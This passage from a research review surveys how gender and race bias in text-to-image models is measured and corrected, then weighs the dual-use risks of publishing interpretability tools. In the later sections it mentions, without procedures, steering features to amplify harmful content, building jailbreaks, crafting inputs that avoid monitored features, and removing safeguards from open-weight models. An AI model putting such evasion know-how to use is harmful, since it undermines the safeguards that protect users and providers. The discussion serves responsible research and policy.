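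*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of seven bias-testing tools with human labels. Two annotators examined 6,000 pictures from three models and could not determine a gender in 12.48% of them, for example because the picture showed several people or someone's back. Many of the tools assigned these pictures a gender anyway. One version of CLIP was meant to discard unclear pictures but also discarded 80.9% of the clear ones, and it overestimated one model's bias by 26.95%. Lyu and colleagues got within 0.47–1.23% of the human result by checking that each picture contained exactly one clear face before using CLIP to classify the person's gender.

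They measured a model's bias by averaging this score over all prompts:

|men − women| / (men + women)

Gender bias can be scored as the absolute difference between the number of men and women in the generated pictures, divided by the total. Fifteen men and five women give a score of 0.5. Because the score can't be negative, chance differences don't cancel out when scores are averaged across prompts. With 20 pictures per prompt, a model that chose each gender with equal probability would still score about 0.18 on average. A small audit can therefore make a balanced model look biased.

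DeepFace's labelling errors may have affected Gupta and Brown's results. One of them checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, but DeepFace would have labelled only about a dozen of the 50 as women. They also ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a label even when it finds no face. They argue that no plausible error could turn an even split into 76.4% men, which is reasonable. Their finding that men made up 57.6% of people in historically female occupations is less certain. A check of 50 pictures cannot rule out that DeepFace mistook a quarter of the women for men. If it did, and made no errors in the other direction, the true share of men in those occupations would be about 43%.

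### People who have no identity

Even a better classifier could not detect the gender or ethnicity of a generated nurse, because the nurse has neither, unlike a real nurse, who can say what hers are. Luccioni and colleagues argue that such a picture only has features that viewers interpret as signs of identity. Labelling it means deciding that a certain jaw looks male or a certain skin tone looks Black, which is the kind of stereotyping the audit is meant to criticise.

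DeepFace has only two gender labels, so an audit that uses it can't record anyone as non-binary. The classifier may also be less accurate for some groups than others. Balestri recounts that a 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers found almost no errors for lighter-skinned men and error rates above 30% for some darker-skinned women. If an image model drew more dark-skinned women, an audit using a classifier like that could miss much of the improvement.

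There is still a good case for labelling generated people by their appearance, because viewers will judge them that way too. If nearly every generated engineer looks like a man, the pictures can reinforce a stereotype even though no real man is in them, and an audit that did not describe appearance could not detect this. The labels are easier to defend as estimates of how viewers perceive a picture than as facts about the person in it. But workforce statistics record how workers describe themselves, so an audit that uses these statistics as a baseline compares perceived identity with self-reported identity.

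Balestri partly avoids racial categories by measuring skin tone. His software corrects for the colour of the lighting, isolates the skin and matches its colour to standard scales. Skin tone can vary continuously, so he doesn't have to sort everyone into a few groups. Lighting can still distort the result, and people of different ethnicities can have the same skin tone.

### Clustering without labels

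Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid assigning an identity to each picture:

1. They combined 17 expressions for ethnicity (including none) with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person", which gave 68 prompts, and generated 2,040 pictures from them.
2. They converted each picture into a vector with a model that answers questions about images, and grouped the vectors into 24 clusters by similarity.
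3. They assigned each picture of a profession to the nearest cluster and counted how many pictures fell into each.

One cluster, which contained mainly pictures from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender, received 40.1% of all profession pictures. The clusters also let the researchers study gender and ethnicity together. The next table covers three of the researchers' five groups of professions and includes only the clusters in which "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms.

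| Professions | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was close to the workforce figures in professions with very few or very many women but showed too few women in mixed professions, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

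The method loses precision. A cluster can mix pictures from prompts for women, non-binary people and people of unspecified gender, so the method's percentages don't measure the share of women. With only 24 clusters for 68 prompts, it also has to merge many identities. The researchers also reintroduce identity categories when they describe a cluster by the words in its prompts.

Another weakness is that the reference pictures come from the models under test. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical headdresses in pictures of Native Americans. If a model generated a Native American accountant in an ordinary suit, the picture might be assigned to a different cluster, and the audit would miss a picture that should count as progress.

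*GLEaN* (2026) blends more than 1,000 pictures from one prompt into a single face, so viewers can see a model's typical "judge" or "drug dealer" and interpret it themselves, without a label on each picture. The blended face makes a strong tendency easy to see but cannot show how many pictures differ from it. *SCALEX* (2025) instead compares the model's internal representation of "a doctor" with those of "male" and "female". It needs no image classifier, but the researcher must still choose the categories.

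### Choosing a baseline

Even with perfect labels, the numbers don't determine which shares would be fair. Take Gupta and Brown's results for Stable Diffusion XL:

| Occupation | Women in pictures | Women in US workforce | Difference from workforce | Difference from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 3% | 4% | −1 point | −47 points |
| Programmer | 3% | 22% | −19 points | −47 points |
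| Nurse | 60% | 87% | −27 points | +10 points |

The measured bias depends on whether the generated images are compared with workforce figures or with equal shares. Pictures of construction workers show almost no bias by one standard and extreme bias by the other. For nurses, the direction of the bias changes. The choice of standard also affects whether Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest model in the study, is an improvement. It comes closest to the workforce figures, but version 1.5 is marginally closer to equal shares.

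The argument for a **workforce baseline** is that a model matching it gives viewers a realistic idea of who does a job and does not add to existing inequality. But this baseline also treats the results of past discrimination as the target. The figures are usually American, although people use these models worldwide, and some occupations are hard to match with official categories. Women make up about 29% of US janitors and 89% of maids, so Gupta and Brown's 46% for "cleaner" is a compromise between two very different jobs.

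A baseline of **equal shares** for each group avoids treating past exclusion as the standard. Lyu and colleagues define a fair model by this baseline, and *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) also tests for a 1:1 ratio. Equal shares suit a company that wants recruitment pictures in which anyone can recognise themselves, but they would be misleading in an article about how few women work in construction. For race, the target share also depends on the number of categories. For white people, it is 25% with four categories and about 17% with the six that DeepFace uses.

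A **population baseline** makes most sense for prompts like "a person", which mention no job. It gives each group a share in proportion to its size, but someone has to choose the population, and the world, the user's country and the model's main market would give very different targets. A small minority could still rarely appear in a set of ten pictures.

To find out whether the model adds bias of its own, researchers also need to compare its output with the training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) explains why this is difficult for Stable Diffusion. Captions in LAION-5B differ from the prompts people write, so the share of women in pictures captioned "lawyer" is not a reliable baseline. The study therefore measures how bias changes with the sampling settings instead.

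These choices are value judgments, and the right one depends on what the pictures are for. Audit results are more useful if they include the raw shares for each occupation, because readers can then apply a different baseline, which they can't do with only an average score that has the baseline built in.

### Features associated with gender, age and race

Audits of outputs can't show where in the network a default comes from. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for its source in Stable Diffusion and in P2, a face generator that takes no prompt. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the narrowest layer of each U-Net, then trained a small classifier to predict gender, age or race from the same layer's activations. A feature's contribution to that prediction is:

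Sᵢ = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) · average gradient

Here sᵢ is the feature's strength and sᵢ′ is a reference value, such as zero. The gradient measures how much the predicted probability of, say, "male" changes with the feature. It is averaged along the path from the reference values to the actual ones. If a feature has a strength of 2, a reference value of zero and an average gradient of 0.1, it contributes 0.2 to the probability.

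Shi and colleagues added up the contributions over 1,000 pictures and strengthened the highest-scoring features during generation. For a balanced set, they chose a group at random with equal probability and strengthened that group's features.

They used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 pictures each of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The table gives the distance from equal shares, where zero is perfect balance. For gender, 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.046 to about 53 to 47.

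| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| Latent Direction, an earlier steering method | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |

The method worked very well for gender and age but did worse than both alternatives for race. It didn't reduce image quality on the usual automatic measure, and the pictures stayed fairly similar to the originals. A comparison on P2 supports choosing sparse features by their calculated contributions. Selecting the most active features instead increased the gender imbalance from 0.226 to 0.303, while the full method reduced it to 0.002.

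The features were less neutral. Those for gender included short hair, a moustache and a side pose, and the side pose was also linked to age because it often appeared in pictures of older men. When the researchers strengthened features for Black people, the pictures often showed short hair. A correction like this can improve the proportions between groups while making the people within each group more stereotypical, and a score based on proportions would not reveal the added stereotyping.

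The method also depends on labels, which it might be expected to replace. For P2, Shi and colleagues used the classifier FairFace to label the pictures used to find the features and to test whether the correction had worked, so any bias in FairFace could affect both steps. For Stable Diffusion, the training labels came from prompts such as "a male old Indian person", so they depended on how the model itself depicts such people. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that generated people have no inherent social identity and suggest that this may be one reason for the weaker results on race.

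### FairFlow

Diffusion transformers lack the narrow middle layer that Shi and colleagues used. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore first searched for influential layers in FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They ran pairs of prompts with the same seed and occupation but a different gender or race. Early in one run, they replaced a layer's output for the image tokens with that layer's output from the other run, then measured how similar the resulting image was to the other run's image.

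Four layers stood out in FLUX.1 [dev] (2, 18, 26 and 54) and six in Stable Diffusion 3 (0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22). The researchers concluded from the attention patterns that the early layers set the rough structure, the middle layers bring in the attribute from the text, and the late layers spread it across the image.

FairFlow then learns a direction c for each attribute and selected layer, and adds it to the image tokens' activations h:

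h′ = (h + αc) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αc‖

The factor α sets the strength of the correction, and the fraction restores the vector's original length to limit damage to the picture. The correction acts only early in denoising and adds 0.056 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 3. An operator sets the proportions by choosing how often to apply each direction.

The researchers tested FairFlow on 100 occupations that they had not used to develop it, with six pictures for each. Their score ranges from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when the groups appear in equal shares. For gender, the score is twice the smaller group's share.

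| Method | FLUX.1 [dev], gender | FLUX.1 [dev], race | SD 3, gender | SD 3, race | SD 3, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Correction at random layers | – | – | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

On FLUX.1 [dev], a gender score of 0.600 means that the smaller gender group made up 30% of the generated people, up from about 4%. The pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before. The main side effect was a drop in an automatic image-quality score, from 0.749 to 0.670, when FairFlow corrected gender and race together in Stable Diffusion 3. In that model, Fair Diffusion, which adds instructions to the prompt, scored 0.648 on gender, higher than FairFlow, but reduced the quality score to 0.484.

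DeepFace also supplied the labels for these results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call the scores "measurement proxies" and say their categories are not meant to fully describe human identity.

### Do these methods explain the bias?

Both methods give researchers control over gender in the pictures, but a balanced set of pictures is weak evidence that the methods have found the cause of the imbalance. The balance comes largely from the operator, who decides how often to push towards each group. Any method that reliably turns a man into a woman in a picture could produce equal shares this way, even if it acted on something unrelated to the model's original bias towards men.

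The random-layer test also indicates that the bias is not confined to the selected layers. Correcting random layers in Stable Diffusion 3 achieved roughly two-thirds of FairFlow's improvement in gender and race, so the selected layers are still better places to intervene.

FairFlow's search also used prompts that stated the attribute, so it shows where the model acts on a word like "female". Auditors want to know why the model draws a man when the prompt specifies only "engineer", which could involve different parts of the network, as Zaleska and colleagues' probes for gender in pictures from vague prompts suggest. Because FairFlow's similarity measure covers the whole picture, a layer could score highly for changing the pose or background.

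Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that bias could grow without such a word through a feedback loop, in which the emerging picture of a man changes the text tokens, and these then make the picture more male. In Stable Diffusion 3, they found that the text tokens of a neutral prompt soon came to resemble those of a prompt for the stereotypical group. FairFlow changes only the image tokens, but the text tokens also moved away from the stereotype, which is good evidence that the picture changes the text tokens. Testing whether the text tokens then make the picture more male would require stopping them from taking up information from the image and checking whether neutral prompts produced fewer men.

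Shi and colleagues come closer to explaining how the model depicts gender, because they identify features such as short hair and can change the pictures in both directions. They do not show why "firefighter" activates the features for men more than the features for women. A fuller explanation would trace those features to the occupation word and then to the training pictures that created the link.

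## Publishing tools and findings that could be misused

Shi and colleagues balanced the number of men and women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of firefighters by strengthening features for women in some pictures and features for men in others. Someone could use the same method to make the pictures less balanced by strengthening only the features for men. Interpretability tools like this are dual use, meaning that people can use them to protect or to harm, so the researchers who develop them have to decide how much to publish.

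### Control in both directions

Lowering a feature's strength weakens whatever the feature represents, and raising it usually does the opposite. A researcher who finds a feature to suppress it has therefore done most of the work needed to amplify it.

Suppressing features and strengthening them don't always work equally well. In one test on FLUX.1 [schnell], Mazur and colleagues removed the cat from 88.9% of pictures by suppressing the features for "cat", but in another, strengthening the features for emptiness rarely removed the cat. Shabalin and colleagues could add an anime style only when the prompt was already related to it. Strengthening a feature also can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

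*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that precise editing can remove private data or dangerous knowledge from a model but could also be used for censorship. For example, an image service could quietly stop its model from drawing a protest symbol.

### Blocking concepts with sparse features

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used sparse features to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from generating unwanted concepts. Cywiński and Deja trained one autoencoder for styles and another for objects, each on activations from one block of the model over 50 denoising steps. They then looked for features that were much more active on pictures with a concept than on pictures without it, and found only about two per object on average. During generation, SAeUron reverses these features where they are unusually active and leaves the others unchanged.

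They tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. In the table, "removed" is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognised the unwanted concept. The average combines this figure with two others that measure how well the model still draws everything else. SalUn and ESD fine-tune the model, while UCE edits its weights with a formula.

| Method | Style removed | Average for styles | Object removed | Average for objects |
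|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 97.9 | 84.2 | 83.7 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.6 | 86.9 | 94.3 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 64.1 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 68.8 | 94.3 | 56.1 |

SAeUron had the best average for styles but was well behind SalUn for objects. ESD and UCE removed objects more reliably than either but did much more damage to other content. Prompts designed to bring a removed concept back succeeded much less often against SAeUron than against the competing methods. SAeUron was less accurate on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data. A follow-up, *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), trains the autoencoder to keep the features of different concepts further apart.

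SAeUron does not change the model's own weights. A company can add it to a hosted service, which increases computing time by about 10%, but anyone with a downloaded copy of the model can run that copy without the autoencoder. Cywiński and Deja published their code and trained autoencoders. They acknowledge in one sentence of their impact statement that people could use the method to promote the content it was designed to block.

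### Two ethics statements

Prakash and colleagues warn that the mechanisms in DreamReader that help to reduce bias could also amplify harmful features, produce more targeted forbidden content or help to build stronger jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. The toolkit's documentation includes the same warning. The researchers also discourage using DreamReader as the sole basis for high-stakes deployment decisions, because the features it finds may not capture the real causes of a model's behaviour.

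This advice could stop a developer from trusting a result too much, but it does not address deliberate misuse, because someone who wants harmful pictures can ignore the documentation.

Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the control that corrects a stop sign's colour could also insert or remove content against the wishes of a user or provider. They consider publishing acceptable because their interventions require white-box access to an open-weight model, and anyone with that access can already fine-tune it. They released their code and transcoders for analysis.

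The 32 released transcoders have about 1.57 million features, far more than the team could check by hand. The researchers inspected roughly 2,000 of them, or 0.13%. They can assess the risks of the method in their statement, but they can't rule out that some of the uninspected features represent harmful content.

### The marginal-risk argument

Mazur and colleagues' defence is a short version of a common argument about marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For an interpretability tool, the full argument is that people can already cause the harm without the tool, that the tool makes the harm only slightly easier to cause, and that defenders gain more from the tool than attackers do.

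Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for testing claims about the marginal risk of open models:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of additional risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with it.
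6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

### Is the harm already possible?

Open image models are clearly being misused. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to generate pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 such models that the researchers labelled individually, 96% depicted women. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM.

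The claim is weaker for closed services, whose users can't freely fine-tune the model or switch off its filters. Without white-box access, attackers can't change a feature directly, but they may still benefit from a published finding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if a company monitors publicly known features, attackers may construct inputs that don't activate them. Mazur and colleagues' argument covers their interventions on open models but not this indirect use.

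### Does the tool make much difference?

Making an existing harm easier to commit can make it much more common. People had long used Photoshop to make fake intimate images, yet Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models added considerable risk, partly because non-experts could easily use a fine-tuned model once someone had shared it. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise in deepfake models mainly to fine-tuning that requires fewer resources. Some of these models needed as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes of training.

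Something similar happened with language models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that the number of models produced each month with their safeguards removed rose from about 89 to 338 after a simple tool replaced the expert procedure for removing them. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Publishing code also helps less skilled users, and publishing trained networks helps people who can't afford to train their own. By this standard, DreamReader's configuration files and online demo make misuse easier than a written description of the same methods would. Mazur and colleagues' release saves other people the cost of training 32 transcoders.

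Even so, neither tool seems to give an attacker much that fine-tuning does not. Mazur and colleagues' tracing is slow and needs an expensive processor, and DreamReader could not reliably add glasses. Fine-tuning is an easier way to make fake pictures of a particular person. This could change as feature-based tools become more reliable.

The result also depends on the baseline. If each new toolkit makes misuse 5% easier than the previous one did, each step looks minor, but ten of them make misuse 63% easier. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes a similar "boiling frog" effect in which AI companies gradually lower their safety standards by comparing themselves with one another. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the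 riskiest models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that decisions about open-weight releases must not depend on comparisons with earlier ones.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than justify a publication by saying that it adds little to the existing literature or that someone else will soon publish the same thing. This is a good test for a new tool, because the field could decide not to build it. It is less convincing as a reply to Mazur and colleagues, since no agreement among researchers could stop people from fine-tuning the models they already have.

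### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

In software security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders because the developer can fix it quickly and send the fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that publishing AI research favours defenders as often. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are much harder to change than software.

Open image models pose a further problem because developers can't update the copies people have downloaded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers work with developers to fix a failure before publishing a detailed analysis of it, and that they sometimes not publish at all. This is sensible for a hosted service, but a fix for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would reach only the people who chose to install it.

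Publication also helps defenders. A hosting company could use SAeUron to block a style or FairFlow to correct a bias, and outside researchers can use published code to check whether such methods work. But SAeUron's scores on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark are weak evidence that it would stop abusive pictures, because the benchmark measures the removal of ordinary styles and objects.

Neither framework is enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has no way of weighing the benefits of a release against its risks. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only the effects on misuse and leave out the wider value of scientific knowledge.

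*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that dual use calls for responsible deployment but does not justify restricting interpretability research. This seems right for DreamReader and for Mazur and colleagues' transcoders, mainly because these tools currently give attackers so little. It is much less certain that defenders gain more than attackers, since the papers on these tools do not measure who uses them or for what.

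### What researchers hold back, and what it costs

Authors don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can release a paper without the code, or the code without the trained networks. Researchers who work with harmful content also use several more specific precautions:

| Practice | Purpose | Cost to other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated data or weights | Keep out anonymous or unsuitable users | People who are refused access can't repeat the work |
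| Blurred figures | Avoid spreading harmful pictures or upsetting readers | Readers can't judge for themselves whether an edit worked |
| Withheld prompts, examples or feature labels | Avoid giving attackers ready-made material | Others can test the general method but not repeat the exact result |
| Generating no harmful pictures | Avoid creating the harm under study | Nobody learns directly what the model can produce |
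| Ethics review | Make authors consider misuse before publication | Little, unless authors remove material to satisfy reviewers |

Restrictions on access can be temporary. A University of Washington team built Grover, a language model that writes fake news, so that others could study the threat. At first the team gave the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email, but it released them openly several months later. LAION still asks researchers to state their affiliation when they request Re-LAION-5B.

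Researchers can learn less about a model if they don't generate images with it. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues relied on the names, tags and descriptions of deepfake models. On the hosting site Civitai, 14.5% of the models tagged "Celebrity" were also tagged "sexy", but only 0.2% were tagged "nude". The site bans sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. The researchers could therefore show that many models were labelled in ways that suggested sexual use, but not how many could produce intimate images.

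Conference ethics checks rely heavily on authors' own judgment. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes the checklist for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Under the checklist's guidance, a paper that improves the quality of image generators may reasonably mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic training algorithm need not. A tool for steering features falls somewhere between these examples.

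Such checklists also ask about safeguards for models and datasets with a high risk of misuse. *ScopeSAE* (2026), an interpretability paper, answers "N/A" because it releases only research code and no new high-risk models or scraped datasets. That is a fair answer to the question as written, but researchers releasing a steering toolkit could give the same answer without addressing how it might be misused.

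A labelled list of a model's features for abuse imagery would be the best candidate for withholding. It would save an attacker from having to search for those features, and few researchers would need it. Researchers who compile such a list could still publish their general method and share the list with authorised testers under supervision.

### Do the precautions work?

OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 illustrates the limits of withholding weights. The company delayed the larger versions because it feared misuse, but two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. The delay could not keep the technology exclusive, though it may have reduced misuse in the meantime.

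Removing models after release can also have some effect, but it does not undo the release. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 add-ons for depicting real people on Civitai, which later banned them. About 5,000 deepfake models reportedly moved to Hugging Face after the ban. The ban may have made many of the others harder to find, but it could not remove copies from people's computers.

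These cases concern language models and hosting sites, so they are poor evidence of whether blurred figures, gated datasets or ethics review prevent misuse of interpretability research. It is easier to see how ethical limits hinder research. Hawkins and colleagues could not measure what the deepfake models produced, and Yamamoto and colleagues excluded unsafe prompts, so it is unknown whether DAO would recognise a forbidden picture. But in both cases the researchers set the limits themselves, so neither shows how often reviewers or gatekeepers block useful work. Organisations that control access could help by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they refuse and why, and whether they later find that what they shared was misused.
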